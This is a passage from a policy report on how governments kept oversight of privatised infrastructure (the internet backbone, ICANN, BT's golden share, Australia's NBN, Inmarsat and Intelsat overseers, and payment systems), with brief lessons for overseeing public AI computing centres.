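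In August 1996 the agency announced that it would stop sponsoring the exchange points, which soon became congested. According to InterNAP, they lost between 10% and 40% of data packets at busy times, which then had to be sent again. InterNAP sold a way of avoiding the exchange points, so it had an interest in a high figure, but customers of other networks complained too. The biggest backbones connected to one another privately instead. In 1997 the largest, UUNET, announced that it would no longer peer with much smaller networks, so smaller networks had to pay to connect, often under agreements that forbade them to reveal the terms.

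Kesan and Shah blame the NSF for setting no minimum performance standards. That is a little harsh, because the call for proposals required exchange points to match the speeds of their attached networks and to be upgradable as demand grew. But the call gave no figures or penalties, and its requirements meant little once the sponsorship ended.

By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the backbone. Kesan and Shah trace this to network effects, which make a network more valuable to each customer as more people join it. In a city with two telephone companies that don't connect, nearly everyone will choose the one with 90% of the subscribers, and it will keep growing whether or not its service is good. If the two must connect, a customer of either can call the whole city, and the larger company's advantage shrinks. Without a rule requiring connection, the large backbones could refuse to connect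 a newcomer or charge it for connecting. Kesan and Shah found that no company had broken into the top group in five years except by buying a member of it. UUNET charged $875 per megabit, about double the price of smaller rivals.

By contrast, *The Digital Handshake* (Kende, 2000), a working paper by an FCC official, concluded that the backbones needed no special interconnection rules because they competed with one another. Kesan and Shah objected that the paper offered no evidence of competition. In a later version, Kende described interconnection as commercial bargaining under ordinary contract and property law, with oversight from antitrust authorities. In 1998 antitrust authorities made MCI sell its internet business before its merger with WorldCom, UUNET's owner, and in 2000 European regulators opposed WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint. Without those decisions, the sceptics would probably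 have been right to doubt competition among the largest backbones.

Later evidence favours Kende. *Internet Peering and Transit*, published by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank with industry funding, reported that the five largest providers had about a third of America's international capacity and that Google and Comcast had entered the top ten. The one-third share isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80%, which measures something different, but Kesan and Shah thought the system prevented such newcomers. Besen and Israel (2013), in *evolution of internet interconnection*, describe a change from a hierarchy with a few backbones at the top to a mesh in which many more networks peer directly.

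Defenders of the handover also credit it with the internet's growth, and they are partly right. The NSF's ban on ordinary commercial traffic could not have lasted once the web arrived, and private companies paid for the expansion. Even Kesan and Shah assume that privatisation was the right course. But NSFNET's traffic was already doubling every seven months around 1989, before the handover, and nobody can test whether the network would have grown faster or slower in the 1990s with a better interconnection rule.

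Little of this argument concerns oversight. Competition eventually eroded the five companies' dominance, but it gave none of them a reason to publish the national statistics that NSFNET had published.

### Security and privacy in the redesign

Kesan and Shah's third group of failures concerns what they call "Code", the hardware and software that determine what people can do on a network. White House reports in 1987 and 1989 had called security important for the planned national research network. But when the NSF redesigned the internet's structure to serve shoppers and companies instead of a small community of academics who largely trusted one another, it did not build in stronger protection. Kesan and Shah say it could have funded a secure way to verify who had sent an email, and they connect the lack of one with the later flood of spam.

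They attribute the omission to which interests were represented. Publishers and software companies lobbied for copyright protection, and a 1991 law required the network to have it, although the government never developed the technology. Privacy and security had no comparable lobby at the time. The only public-interest group in the consultation was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, led by Kapor, which concentrated on fair competition.

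Kesan and Shah claim only that the government could have acted. This caution is sensible, because security built deep into a network makes some later inventions harder and can slow the network down, and the engineers of 1993 might have chosen badly. But the government lost the chance to decide whether to build it in, because after 1995 a change to the network's basic design needed the cooperation of companies that had no duty to make it. A state that hands over an AI centre would lose a similar chance if the hardware and scheduling software could not record what testers need, because it would be asking the new owner to pay for rebuilding a working system.

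### Domain names: a contractor with a monopoly

The government held on to the domain name system much longer than the backbone. This system translates names such as yahoo.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root, at the top of the system, is a master list of the endings, such as .com and .org, and of the machines that hold the records for each. Whoever controls the root can add or remove endings.

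In January 1993 the NSF gave Network Solutions, a small company, the job of registering domain names under a five-year agreement that paid its costs plus a fixed fee, about $4 million in all. A larger contractor bought Network Solutions in 1995 for $3.9 million and asked the NSF to let it charge the public for registration. The NSF agreed to $100 per name for the first two years and $50 a year afterwards, without inviting anyone else to bid. Network Solutions registered more than 70,000 names a month in 1996, and over 90% of its business with new customers was fully automated. In March 2000 the security company VeriSign agreed to buy it for $21 billion.

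The contractor also used the records as leverage. Anyone could look up the owner of a name in a free public directory. In March 1999, shortly before rival sellers of names were to enter the market, Network Solutions redirected the directory's visitors to its own website and claimed the data as its customer list. Its agreement with the government required it to hand over a copy of the data when the agreement ended, but did not say whether it could keep registering names, and the company indicated that it would continue without supervision. The settlement that September opened the retail business to competitors, who paid Network Solutions $6 a year for each name, while the company kept the central register for .com. A 2001 deal dropped a requirement to separate the retail business from the register and gave VeriSign a presumptive right to renew its control of .com.

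The same could happen to the user records of an AI computing centre. In the invented example of the 4,000-GPU centre, the logs became the buyer's confidential property by default. Network Solutions went further and got better terms by claiming data that the public had used freely for years.

### Ending American stewardship of the root

In 1998 the government recognised the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new Californian non-profit, as the manager of the domain name system. Kesan and Shah judged its early years harshly. It met behind closed doors until the Commerce Department objected, and its founders had settled its rules in private talks with Network Solutions. But the department kept some control. ICANN ran the root functions under a federal contract, and officials at the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) checked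 and authorised each change to the root before VeriSign made it. These checks were mostly clerical, but the contract mattered because the government could in principle award it to another organisation if ICANN misbehaved.

On 14 March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up this role if ICANN could coordinate a proposal with broad support. The proposal had to strengthen decision-making shared among companies, engineers, civil society and governments, keep the system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that used the service, and keep the internet open. The NTIA said it would reject any proposal that put a government or an intergovernmental body in its place. It left the date flexible and extended the contract for a year when the proposal was not ready by September 2015.

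A set of powers in ICANN's bylaws replaced the threat of losing the contract. They are held by a body called the Empowered Community, whose five members are groups within ICANN that represent the regional address registries, the managers of country domains, the businesses and others concerned with general domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. The members can reject a budget or a change to the bylaws, remove individual directors, and recall the whole board if four of the five agree and no more than one objects. ICANN cannot change its most important bylaws without their consent. People who believe that ICANN has broken its own rules can take it to an independent panel whose rulings bind ICANN. The bylaws also set out a process for moving the root functions to another operator, which serves some of the purpose of a step-in right, although the community would start it instead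 of the state.

These powers were in place before the government left. Congress had barred the NTIA from spending money on giving up the role, but the ban expired with the budget year on 30 September 2016. That day, a federal judge in Texas denied four states' request to stop the transition, and the contract lapsed at midnight. Most internet users would have noticed no change, and the same staff kept processing changes to the root, now at a new ICANN affiliate.

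### What has tested the bylaws since

The community has used its milder powers, starting with its approval of a bylaw change in 2017, but through 2025 it had never rejected a budget or recalled the board. The threat of these steps might be enough to restrain the board, or the community's five groups might have interests too different to act together easily. It isn't clear from the record so far which explanation is right.

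Independent panels have ruled against ICANN on procedure, but challengers who win can still wait years for anything to change. In 2021 one panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws by avoiding a decision on whether the winner of the .web auction, whose bid VeriSign had secretly financed, had broken the rules. The panel told the board to make that decision but did not take the domain away from the winner. In late 2022 another panel found that ICANN had breached its own standards in how it removed price caps on .org, but did not restore the caps.

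The biggest public dispute was over .org, the domain ending charities usually use. In November 2019 the Internet Society, the non-profit that owned the .org registry, agreed to sell it to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. ICANN's board refused its consent on 30 April 2020, relying on the registry's contract, which required ICANN to approve a change of control, rather than on the Empowered Community's powers. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, had urged ICANN to refuse shortly before the decision, so a government still had influence, though it was a state government acting under charity law.

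After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN declined, saying its job was to keep the system working for everyone, whatever the provocation. If the NTIA had still been approving changes to the root, Washington would have faced pressure to use it to sanction Russia, so the lack of a government role probably protected the system. An AI evaluation facility might benefit from similar distance from government if companies in several countries are to trust it with unreleased models.

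But a body that must act quickly against one dangerous user should not copy the rest of the design. ICANN's bylaws protect it from capture by making it answer to many groups, and the .web dispute has lasted for years. Stopping an unsafe training run may require a decision within hours.

### The agreement that Washington kept

The government kept some control over domain names after 2016. The agreement that the NSF signed with Network Solutions in 1993 survives, much amended, between the Commerce Department and the company now called Verisign. It no longer covers the root, but it still gives the government some control, mostly over .com. It limits the wholesale price that Verisign may charge for each .com name and bars the company from selling those names directly to the public.

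How much the limit restrains Verisign depends on who is in office. In 2012 the department froze the price at $7.85 a year. In 2018 it let Verisign raise the price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. Verisign used all four increases, and the price reached $10.26 in September 2024. Across more than 150 million names, the extra $2.41 adds over $360 million a year. The NTIA raised concerns about prices that summer, but the agreement renewed automatically in November 2024 for six more years. It allows further increases from late October 2026.

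The renewal is automatic unless the department gives notice, so if the department does nothing, it keeps its power and the terms stay the same. A federal official can still refuse to renew and reopen the price. No official has had an equivalent power over the backbone since 1995.

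## How have governments held privatised telecom companies to public duties?

The Commerce Department's remaining power over .com comes from a 1993 contract written without an exit in mind. Governments that sold telephone and satellite companies usually knew they were leaving, and some planned how to keep some control over the new owners. Britain kept a special share in British Telecom. Australia sold its telephone company, later built a state broadband network, and set legal conditions that had to be met before that network could be sold. The countries that set up the satellite operator Inmarsat kept a small treaty organisation to supervise it.

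### Britain's special share in British Telecom

The British government floated British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company, on the stock market in December 1984 and raised £3.9 billion. It sold most of its remaining shares in 1991 and 1993 for about £5 billion each time. It kept one special share, which let it block a takeover and appoint two non-executive directors, according to Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives.

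Such a share works through a company's articles of association, the internal rules that shareholders can normally change by a vote. A Treasury minister listed the usual clauses in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament's proceedings. No person or group acting together could hold more than 15% of the company, and the directors could take away the votes attached to any excess. Shareholders couldn't remove this limit without the government's written consent. The government could hand the share back to the company at any time for its face value, usually £1. Some of these shares, mainly those connected with defence or security, had extra clauses on directors' nationality, foreign ownership or the sale of important assets. A later one, in the Green Investment Bank, protected the company's purpose instead of its ownership.

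The shares carried no votes at general meetings, and ministers could not use them to interfere in the day-to-day business. The BT share let ministers stop a foreign company from buying BT, but it gave them no right to inspect the network or order repairs, and it did not fund inspectors. The two directors presumably saw the board's papers, and the share gave the state no closer view of how BT ran its system.

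### How the shares ended

A folder of Treasury papers that opens with Leahy's *BP Sale* (1987) contains letters in which ministers explained why they held these shares. The state wanted to keep some companies under British control permanently, for defence or strategic reasons, and to protect others from takeover for a few years while they adjusted to private ownership.

Many of the temporary special shares had a fixed expiry date. Hansard (1995) lists twelve regional electricity companies in England and Wales whose special shares all expired on 31 March 1995. The special shares in the naval dockyards at Rosyth and Devonport were instead set to end when nuclear works were completed. BT's special share had no expiry date or end condition. Hansard (1998) records that by November 1998 the government had issued 51 special shares and still held 20. Most of the temporary ones had expired.

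A fixed end date for a government's special share spares ministers an awkward decision about when to give it up. In December 1987 ministers agreed that Amersham International, privatised a few years earlier, no longer needed the protection of such a share. But the stock market had just crashed, and giving up the share looked politically difficult, so they leaned towards announcing that they had no present plans to redeem it. Lord Young, the trade secretary, warned against drifting into a position where "quite illogically, such shares acquire a protected status".

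BT's share had no end date, so a minister had to decide to give it up. In July 1997, the day before BT's annual meeting, Margaret Beckett told Parliament that the government was willing to redeem the share. According to Hansard (1997), she gave no reason beyond "careful consideration of the specific issues involved" and said that the decision had no implications for other companies. BT paid £1 for the share on 10 September. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the share had existed to prevent a hostile foreign takeover and that BT said it no longer needed the protection. BT was then trying to merge with MCI, one of the companies that had built NSFNET. The government gave a fuller reason in 2002, when it gave up its share in Cable and Wireless, another telecom company. According to Hansard (2002), it did so to let the company buy and sell businesses without first asking for consent.

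### How often ministers used the shares

Ministers made very little use of their golden shares. In February 2000 the Treasury was asked how often ministers had intervened in the previous year. It listed 25 companies and found only three cases, all of them consents to restructuring that the companies had requested, though it said it hadn't had time to check for others (Hansard, 2000). On another occasion, according to The Independent, the Treasury had trouble recalling how many golden shares it still owned.

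The shares may have been useful even though governments rarely used them. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament in 1982 that the powers over Britoil, a state oil company he was about to sell, would probably never be needed, because their existence would deter unwelcome buyers. Under Britoil's articles, if anyone bid for more than half of the company, the special share would automatically outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution.

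In December 1987 the oil company BP bought 14.7% of Britoil anyway and offered to buy almost 30%. Treasury officials drew up five options, ranging from using the share against every bidder to redeeming it at once. One official argued that Britoil had had five years to establish itself and that only a national interest could justify protecting it indefinitely. BP evidently doubted that ministers would use the veto, and the papers show that it had some reason to. A veto over the owner of an AI computing company would have the same weakness, because a determined buyer can force the state to decide in a hurry if it hasn't settled in advance what it would refuse.

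Other governments kept similar powers. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, Bortolotti and Faccio studied 141 companies in developed countries that governments had floated on stock markets before 1997. They traced indirect as well as direct holdings. In 1996, for example, German public bodies held 1.77% of the airline Lufthansa directly but controlled 50.7% of its votes, including those held through the state railway, a state development bank and other companies. They also checked whether each government had special powers such as a veto over takeovers.

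They found that governments still controlled 62.4% of the firms at the end of 2000. Common-law countries typically used special shares, while civil-law countries kept large stakes. The state was the largest owner in just under 30% of the firms, so roughly half of the 62.4% seems to rest on special shares alone. The figure is good evidence that governments often sell shares but keep power over who owns the company. It is weak evidence about oversight, because a firm with a share like BT's would count as controlled even if nobody in government knew how well its network worked.

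### The European limits on special shares

One option for Britoil had been to accept any bidder that moved the company's headquarters to Scotland. A Treasury lawyer warned that European law might not allow this, because an English company could meet the condition more easily than a German one.

Portugal privatised Portugal Telecom in five stages from 1995 and kept 500 special shares that carried a veto over major changes. On 30 June 2010 the government used them to block the €7.15 billion sale of the company's stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, to Spain's Telefónica. About 74% of shareholders had voted for the deal, according to RTTNews' *EU Court Rules Portuguese Government's Golden Share In Portugal Telecom Illegal*.

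Eight days later the European Court of Justice (2010), the European Union's highest court, ruled in a case brought by the European Commission that the shares restricted the free movement of capital without justification. The shares gave Portugal more influence than the size of its holding warranted, which could put off investors from other member states. Portugal argued that it needed the veto to keep the network available in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack, but the court replied that Portugal had not explained how the veto would do that, as Courthouse News reported.

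*Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* notes that the court has consistently condemned governments for reserving special rights in privatised companies, whether through shares or ordinary legislation. An EU government that wanted a special share in an AI computing company would therefore have to tie each veto to a specific danger. A right to block buyers that will not admit safety testers looks easier to defend than a general right to block buyers, though no ruling on AI infrastructure has tested this.

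### Australia's conditions for selling its broadband network

Australia set conditions on selling its stake in a new national broadband company. The Labor government announced the state-led company, NBN Co, in April 2009, after Australia had already privatised Telstra, its national telephone company. NBN Co would build a national broadband network at a cost of up to A$43 billion over eight years. The government planned to share ownership with private investors and to sell down its own stake within five years of completion, if market conditions and security allowed.

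A 2011 law dropped the five-year deadline and kept NBN Co fully in state hands until it had finished building. The minister who introduced it, Anthony Albanese, said that this would keep the company focused on the government's policy aims during construction, instead of on the risks and rewards that private investors would care about. The law also set out four steps before any sale:

1. The communications minister declares that the network is built and fully operational.
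2. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, reports on the regulation of the network.
3. A joint committee of both houses of Parliament examines the report.
4. The finance minister declares that market conditions are suitable.

Only the first step happened, in December 2020 under a conservative government. No sale process followed, partly because the remaining steps would have taken a long time, according to iTnews' *Gov introduces bill to prevent NBN Co from being sold*. After Labor returned to office, its ministers told NBN Co in December 2022 that it would stay public "for the foreseeable future". In October 2024 they introduced a bill to repeal the route to a sale. Both houses passed it on 26 March 2025, and it came into force two days later.

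The government said the bill would give consumers, internet retailers and NBN Co certainty. ACCAN (2024), Australia's consumer body for telecommunications, supported it, arguing that NBN Co is a monopoly supplier of an essential service. The opposition's spokesman called the bill a "sad stunt" and said nobody was proposing a sale.

Selling NBN Co would have looked very bad in the national accounts. Griffiths's briefing for members of parliament, *National Broadband Network Companies Amendment (Commitment to Public Ownership) Bill 2024*, reports that shareholders had contributed A$30.5 billion to the company by 2024. The responsible department had valued the state's investment at A$19.5 billion a year earlier, and the company lost A$1.2 billion in 2023–24. A sale at around that valuation would have turned a paper loss into a real one. By committing to public ownership, Australia therefore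 gave up an option that few governments would have wanted to use soon.

The *National Broadband Network Companies Amendment (Commitment to Public Ownership) Act 2025* doesn't make public ownership permanent either. As Griffiths explains, one Parliament cannot bind the next, although a government that wants to sell must now get a new law through both houses. That makes a sale harder, but the Act also repealed the framework for limiting private ownership and control of NBN Co, along with reporting duties that would have applied once the state no longer owned all of it. A future government in a hurry could write a short sale law without an inquiry, a committee or those protections. It might have been safer to declare that the network should stay public and also keep the old steps in place.

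Conditions of this kind give the public time and information before an exit but do nothing afterwards. Continuing oversight of NBN Co comes from regulation, which the 2025 law did not change. In October 2023, for example, the competition regulator accepted new rules that determine the maximum prices NBN Co can charge retailers. Australia still uses the same approach for Telstra, long after selling it. Telstra's licence requires it to keep a range of products for people on low incomes, as the Australian Government (2025) pointed out when it defended the 2025 law.

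State ownership hasn't kept the whole service in state hands, either. NBN Co has agreed with Amazon to move its satellite customers, about 75,000 homes and businesses, to Amazon's low-orbit satellites from late 2026 through 2028. It will remain publicly owned but depend on a private operator to serve its most remote customers. A public computing centre could also come to depend on a private company by renting part of its capacity from a cloud provider. A ban on selling the centre would not prevent this, so safety testers would need rights over rented machines as well as owned ones.

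### Inmarsat and the organisation that stayed

Inmarsat's founders wanted to sell its satellite business, but ships in distress depended on it. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a treaty in 1976 to set up Inmarsat as an intergovernmental organisation, and it began operating in 1982. According to the International Mobile Satellite Organization, Inmarsat's 89 member states began to realise around 1990 that it might not survive financially without major changes. In 1998 they agreed to move the business into a private company from April 1999.

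The original treaty organisation continued as the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which now has 112 member states. It has no satellites and oversees the company's public duties. The main duty concerns the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, through which ships in trouble can alert rescue centres on land by satellite and all ships can receive storm and navigation warnings. Ships of 300 gross tonnage and over, and passenger ships carrying more than twelve passengers, must comply with the system on international voyages.

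IMSO and Inmarsat signed a public services agreement in 1999. The contents list of the French version, IMSO's *Accord de services publics* (2024), includes broad duties besides the distress service: to avoid discrimination, serve peaceful purposes, compete fairly and try to reach every region that needed mobile satellite communications. The two sides replaced the agreement on 9 September 2025, and the public service obligations in the new text cover only the recognised distress and safety services, which are also the duties an outsider can most easily measure.

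Under IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), Inmarsat must provide these services at all times. It must give three years' notice before it changes or drops part of them and five years' notice before it ends them. Even then, it needs written confirmation from IMSO and the endorsement of IMO. It must supply technical information in the form and as often as IMSO decides after consulting it. It must also regularly rehearse its plans for a satellite failure with IMSO present.

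If IMSO has credible information about a breach and informal talks fail, it sends a confidential warning letter with a deadline. Next it sends a letter of non-compliance, which also goes to the head of IMO. If Inmarsat still hasn't fixed the problem, IMSO recommends that IMO attach conditions to its recognition of the service, suspend it or withdraw it. IMO's decision is final, and the agreement ends if IMO withdraws recognition. Losing recognition would hurt the company, since it allows shipowners to use the service to meet the safety rules.

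Inmarsat pays a fixed annual fee towards IMSO's costs. The member states approve the budget and divide it by formula among all the companies that IMSO oversees, so a company can raise concerns about the size of its bill but does not set it. If IMO withdraws recognition because Inmarsat has not fixed a breach, Inmarsat must keep paying its share until the end of the two-year budget period. Companies and regulators often argue over who should fund oversight after a sale, and a fee like this is one of the cleaner answers. However, if Inmarsat became insolvent, IMSO would have to rely on the other companies it oversees for funding.

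Unlike the holder of BT's special share, IMSO has no say over who buys Inmarsat. Some transfers of the agreement require its consent, but a merger or an acquisition does not. When the American company Viasat bought Inmarsat in May 2023, its representatives met IMSO's director general after the deal closed and promised to keep the agreement. The change of owner mattered less because the duties stayed with the company. IMSO can veto changes to a few clauses in the companies' articles, and it still owns the name "Inmarsat", which it licenses to the company for free.

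### What IMSO did when the service failed

Inmarsat broke the rules twice in 2023. IMSO describes both breaches in its annual report to IMO, *Analysis and assessment of the GMDSS performance of Inmarsat Global Limited* (2024), which IMO made public.

On 16 April a satellite over the Pacific failed, and Inmarsat moved the distress service to older spare satellites. For more than two hours 84% of the region had no service, and 76% had none for another three hours and 38 minutes. Delays to ship warnings continued until 18 April. IMSO heard on 17 April that the warnings were intermittent, but a member state reported the next day that there were none.

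In June the company rehearsed its backup arrangements for the Pacific in one of its four exercises that year. On 31 August the same satellite failed again, the backup procedure again had problems, and 84% of the region lost the distress service for three hours and 26 minutes.

IMO's rules require operators to be able to restore service within one hour, so both failures were breaches. The rules also require 99.9% availability, and the Pacific region reached 99.91% over the whole year. An overseer that checked only the annual average would have found nothing wrong. The same could happen with an AI computing centre if its contract measured oversight as a yearly percentage, such as the share of jobs with complete logs, because the few missing logs might belong to the dangerous jobs.

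IMSO wrote to Inmarsat on 11 October about the breaches, the first of which had happened almost six months earlier. It took part in a detailed exercise in London in November and watched a live demonstration at a backup station in Italy in February 2024. Inmarsat retrained its operators, rewrote the procedure and began testing it every month. There is no sign of a financial penalty, and the 2025 agreement gives IMSO no power to impose fines.

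That response was slow but serious, and it depended on access that a regulator who only reads reports would lack. IMSO's staff attend the rehearsals, usually in person. After running one remotely in October 2023, IMSO concluded that remote exercises could not replace visits. Of the four functions of safety oversight, IMSO can see and test the service, and it can pay for its staff. Its power to intervene is weaker, because it can't take over the satellites, and removing recognition takes a long series of letters and deadlines. That process is tolerable for a service that is supposed to stay on, but it would be too slow to stop an unsafe training run, as would ICANN's procedures.

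IMSO can also put pressure on governments, which a regulator inside one country would find harder. The Dutch government planned to stop protecting frequencies that an Inmarsat ground station used, to make room for 5G mobile services. IMSO pressed the Dutch and Greek authorities for assurances until Inmarsat had moved the affected services to Greece. In another case, a deactivated terminal on a Moroccan ship kept sending false distress alerts, and Morocco's maritime authority had it removed within a day of IMSO's request.

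### A second operator

For its first two decades as an overseer, IMSO could hardly use the threat that IMO would withdraw recognition from Inmarsat, because ships would then have lost the only satellite distress service that IMSO supervised.

IMO's criteria for recognition cover any satellite system, and a government can apply on a company's behalf. Lyall (2004), a law professor who had doubts about the privatisations from the start, noted that developments at sea might lead to a wider mandate for IMSO. Member states amended its treaty in 2006 and again in 2008, and its assembly approved a standard agreement for any company that IMO recognises. IMSO's *Reference Public Service Agreement* (2026) leaves the company's name blank. Iridium, an American satellite company, signed its own agreement in April 2019 (The Maritime Executive, *Iridium Signs Historic Public Services Agreement for GMDSS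 Services*, 2019). Inmarsat's new 2025 agreement brought its terms into line with the standard agreement.

IMSO, which began as the leftover part of one company's privatisation, thus became the supervisor of a market. The change brought it a second source of fees and made its threat to withdraw recognition more believable. IMSO must also now treat companies evenly, since it has promised that its general terms will not discriminate between them. A body set up to oversee one privatised AI computing centre could grow in the same way if its founding law covered any provider that meets the criteria, though a cloud company would need some reason to apply. Iridium applied because it needed recognition to sell a distress service that met the rules.

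### Intelsat's weaker overseer

Intelsat, another satellite organisation created by governments, went private in 2001 under a similar arrangement. Its original treaty body survived as the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which was responsible for holding the company to three "core principles": maintaining global connections and coverage, serving its "lifeline" customers (countries that depended heavily on its satellites), and giving everyone access without discrimination.

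The two organisations look like twins on paper, but ITSO has had a harder time.

| | Inmarsat and IMSO | Intelsat and ITSO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privatisation | 1999 | 2001 |
| Main duty | Keep the ships' distress service running | Global coverage, lifeline customers, equal access |
| Funding | Fee under contract; member states approve the budget | Payments by Intelsat "on a good faith basis" |
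| Main sanction | Loss of IMO recognition | US licence conditions; loss of certain frequencies |
| Latest change of owner | Viasat, 2023 | SES, 2025 |

Funding has been the clearest problem. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) describes concerns in recent years that Intelsat's payments were too small for proper oversight. ITSO sought a new agreement with SES, the Luxembourg satellite company that bought Intelsat in 2025, and ITSO officials have been discussing how to fund the organisation's work.

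Its duties have also been expiring. The last contracts with lifeline customers ended in 2019, according to the FCC. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) shows that its director general has since recommended new measures to protect those customers. One of the three promises ITSO was meant to oversee has lapsed because it was written into contracts with an end date and nobody had arranged a replacement.

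ITSO had no fixed end date. Its treaty had to last at least twelve years, after which two-thirds of the member states voting at a meeting could end it. The law review article *Communication Breakdown* listed ITSO's possible closure in 2013 among the risks to universal service. ITSO stayed open, and its members decided at their 35th assembly that Intelsat's obligations were as important as they had been in 2001. But in 2020 Intelsat proposed that a simpler condition in its American licences should replace its agreement with ITSO when the treaty ends.

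ITSO's best protection is the US licences for satellites that use frequencies Intelsat inherited from the treaty organisation. Under the conditions that the FCC (2020) was reviewing, Intelsat had to remain a party to its agreement with ITSO, and nobody could count as its successor for licensing purposes without taking on the same obligations. The FCC kept the ITSO conditions when it approved SES's takeover of Intelsat, according to ITSO's *Letter to All Parties* (2025). Since January 2017, the treaty has also allowed the inherited frequencies to go to another company that signs a public services agreement if Intelsat gives them up or misuses them (ITSO, 2026).

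So each body's power comes from something outside its own agreement that the company needs, which is IMO's recognition for Inmarsat and an American licence for Intelsat. ITSO's trouble shows that an overseer can have the backing of a licensing authority and still be unable to pay its staff.

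## Why do some states run the payment system themselves while others hand it to a separate body?

IMSO and ITSO oversee satellites that they couldn't operate themselves. Central banks are better placed with payments, because banks settle what they owe one another by moving money between accounts at the central bank. Anyone who runs a major payment system therefore usually needs a service that only the central bank can provide. Even so, states organise payments very differently. Brazil's central bank runs the country's instant payment system, while a non-profit company owned by banks runs India's. The US Federal Reserve competes with a private operator, and in 2017 the Bank of England took over a system that a bank-owned company had been running.

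### What a payment system does

When someone buys a house, the buyer's bank has to get the money to the seller's bank. A payment system does this through rules, computers, a messaging network, and contracts with the participating banks. The last step is settlement, in which the central bank moves the sum from one bank's account to the other's.

House buyers in Britain often use CHAPS, the system for high-value payments. CHAPS settles each payment individually on the Bank of England's central ledger, the Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS), instead of adding up many payments and settling the difference. In the second quarter of 2026 it carried about 215,000 payments a day worth £412 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*. The Bank's *Payment and settlement statistics* (2025) show that CHAPS handles 0.4% of British payments by number but 91%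 by value. The median CHAPS payment is £4,668, so a failure affects ordinary people as well as banks.

A bank that doesn't receive the money it is owed may be unable to make its own payments, so a payment system fault lasting several days could get sound banks into trouble. Customers can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful bank, because the banks all depend on the same system. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault kept RTGS, the Bank of England's settlement system, closed from 6 am until 12.20 pm. The Bank of England settled every payment by the end of the day, but an afternoon fault would have left much less time to do so.

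### Brazil's central bank does everything

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. People use it to send money within seconds, at any hour, to a phone number or a code instead of a bank account number. The central bank owns Pix, runs its settlement system and user directory, and writes the rules. Banks and payment companies build the apps. Any institution with more than 500,000 active customer accounts must take part, so the biggest banks couldn't stay out and wait for the system to fail. Kesan and Shah wanted a similar rule for the internet backbone.

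The usual objection to state-run payment systems is that the state also regulates their competitors. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, and it licenses and supervises companies that compete with it. In June 2020, less than five months before Pix opened, the bank ordered Visa and Mastercard to suspend a new payment service inside WhatsApp, saying it needed to assess the effects on competition. It authorised the service the following March, when Pix was already well established.

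Defenders can answer the charge of greed by pointing out that the central bank has no shareholders and that private companies still serve the customers. But its officials' reputations depend partly on the system they built. Though the WhatsApp decision may have been entirely reasonable, outsiders can't tell whether the central bank would have made the same decision if it hadn't been preparing its own product.

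### America's public competitor

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, competes openly with private companies under a pricing rule. American employers usually pay wages, and utilities usually collect bills, through a network that processes payments in batches. The network has two operators, the Federal Reserve and The Clearing House, a company owned by large commercial banks. The two exchange payments, so a bank that uses one can reach a bank that uses the other.

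Under the Monetary Control Act of 1980, the Federal Reserve must set its fees to recover, over the long run, all its costs plus the taxes a private company would have paid and the profit its investors would have expected. If a service costs $100 million a year to run, and a similar private company would pay $5 million in tax and need $10 million in profit, the Federal Reserve would have to collect $115 million. Without this rule, it could undercut The Clearing House because it is part of the state.

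A weakness of the rule is that the Federal Reserve calculates the imaginary taxes and profits itself. It also supervises many of the banks that own its competitor, The Clearing House. But a bank that dislikes the Federal Reserve's prices can move to The Clearing House, which gives the Federal Reserve a reason to keep its costs down. Under this arrangement, the country pays for two payment systems.

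A similar rule for public AI computing could harm safety oversight. A public centre that employed safety testers would have to include their pay in its prices, so a private cloud company without testers would look cheaper. This is an inference from payment systems, but the price calculation would work the same way. A government that wanted both fair competition and oversight could fund the testers from taxes and leave their pay out of the calculation.

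### India's non-profit company

India's central bank and the country's banking association set up the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) in 2008. It is a non-profit company owned by banks, including several state-owned ones, and the central bank authorises and supervises it. NPCI runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016 and lets a customer of one bank pay a customer of another through any of several competing apps.

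This arrangement separates the regulator from the operator, but the member banks might run NPCI for their own benefit. There is some evidence for this, since NPCI's 30% limit on any one app's share of UPI payments doesn't apply to apps offered by banks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NPCI extends 30% UPI market share deadline for 3rd party apps*. However, the banks' apps haven't gained much from the exemption, because NPCI has never enforced the limit on the apps that were already above it.

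On 5 November 2020, NPCI announced that an outside company's app may not start more than 30% of all UPI payments, measured over the previous three months. NPCI's stated aim, in its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), was to provide "diverse opportunity" as the system grew. By then UPI was already handling over two billion payments a month. Apps above the limit had until the end of 2022 to get below it.

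On 2 December 2022, four weeks before the deadline, NPCI gave third-party payment apps until the end of 2024 to comply with its cap on their share of UPI volume. Its circular, *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022), also called on smaller providers to grow. In December 2024, NPCI extended the deadline again, to 31 December 2026. A third extension is likely, though probably a shorter one, and NPCI had made no decision by 30 November, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026).

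| Share of UPI payments | October 2024 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All other apps | 14.9% | 23.0% |

At this pace, Google Pay would fall below 30% in about eight months, while PhonePe, owned by the American retailer Walmart, would take almost twelve years.

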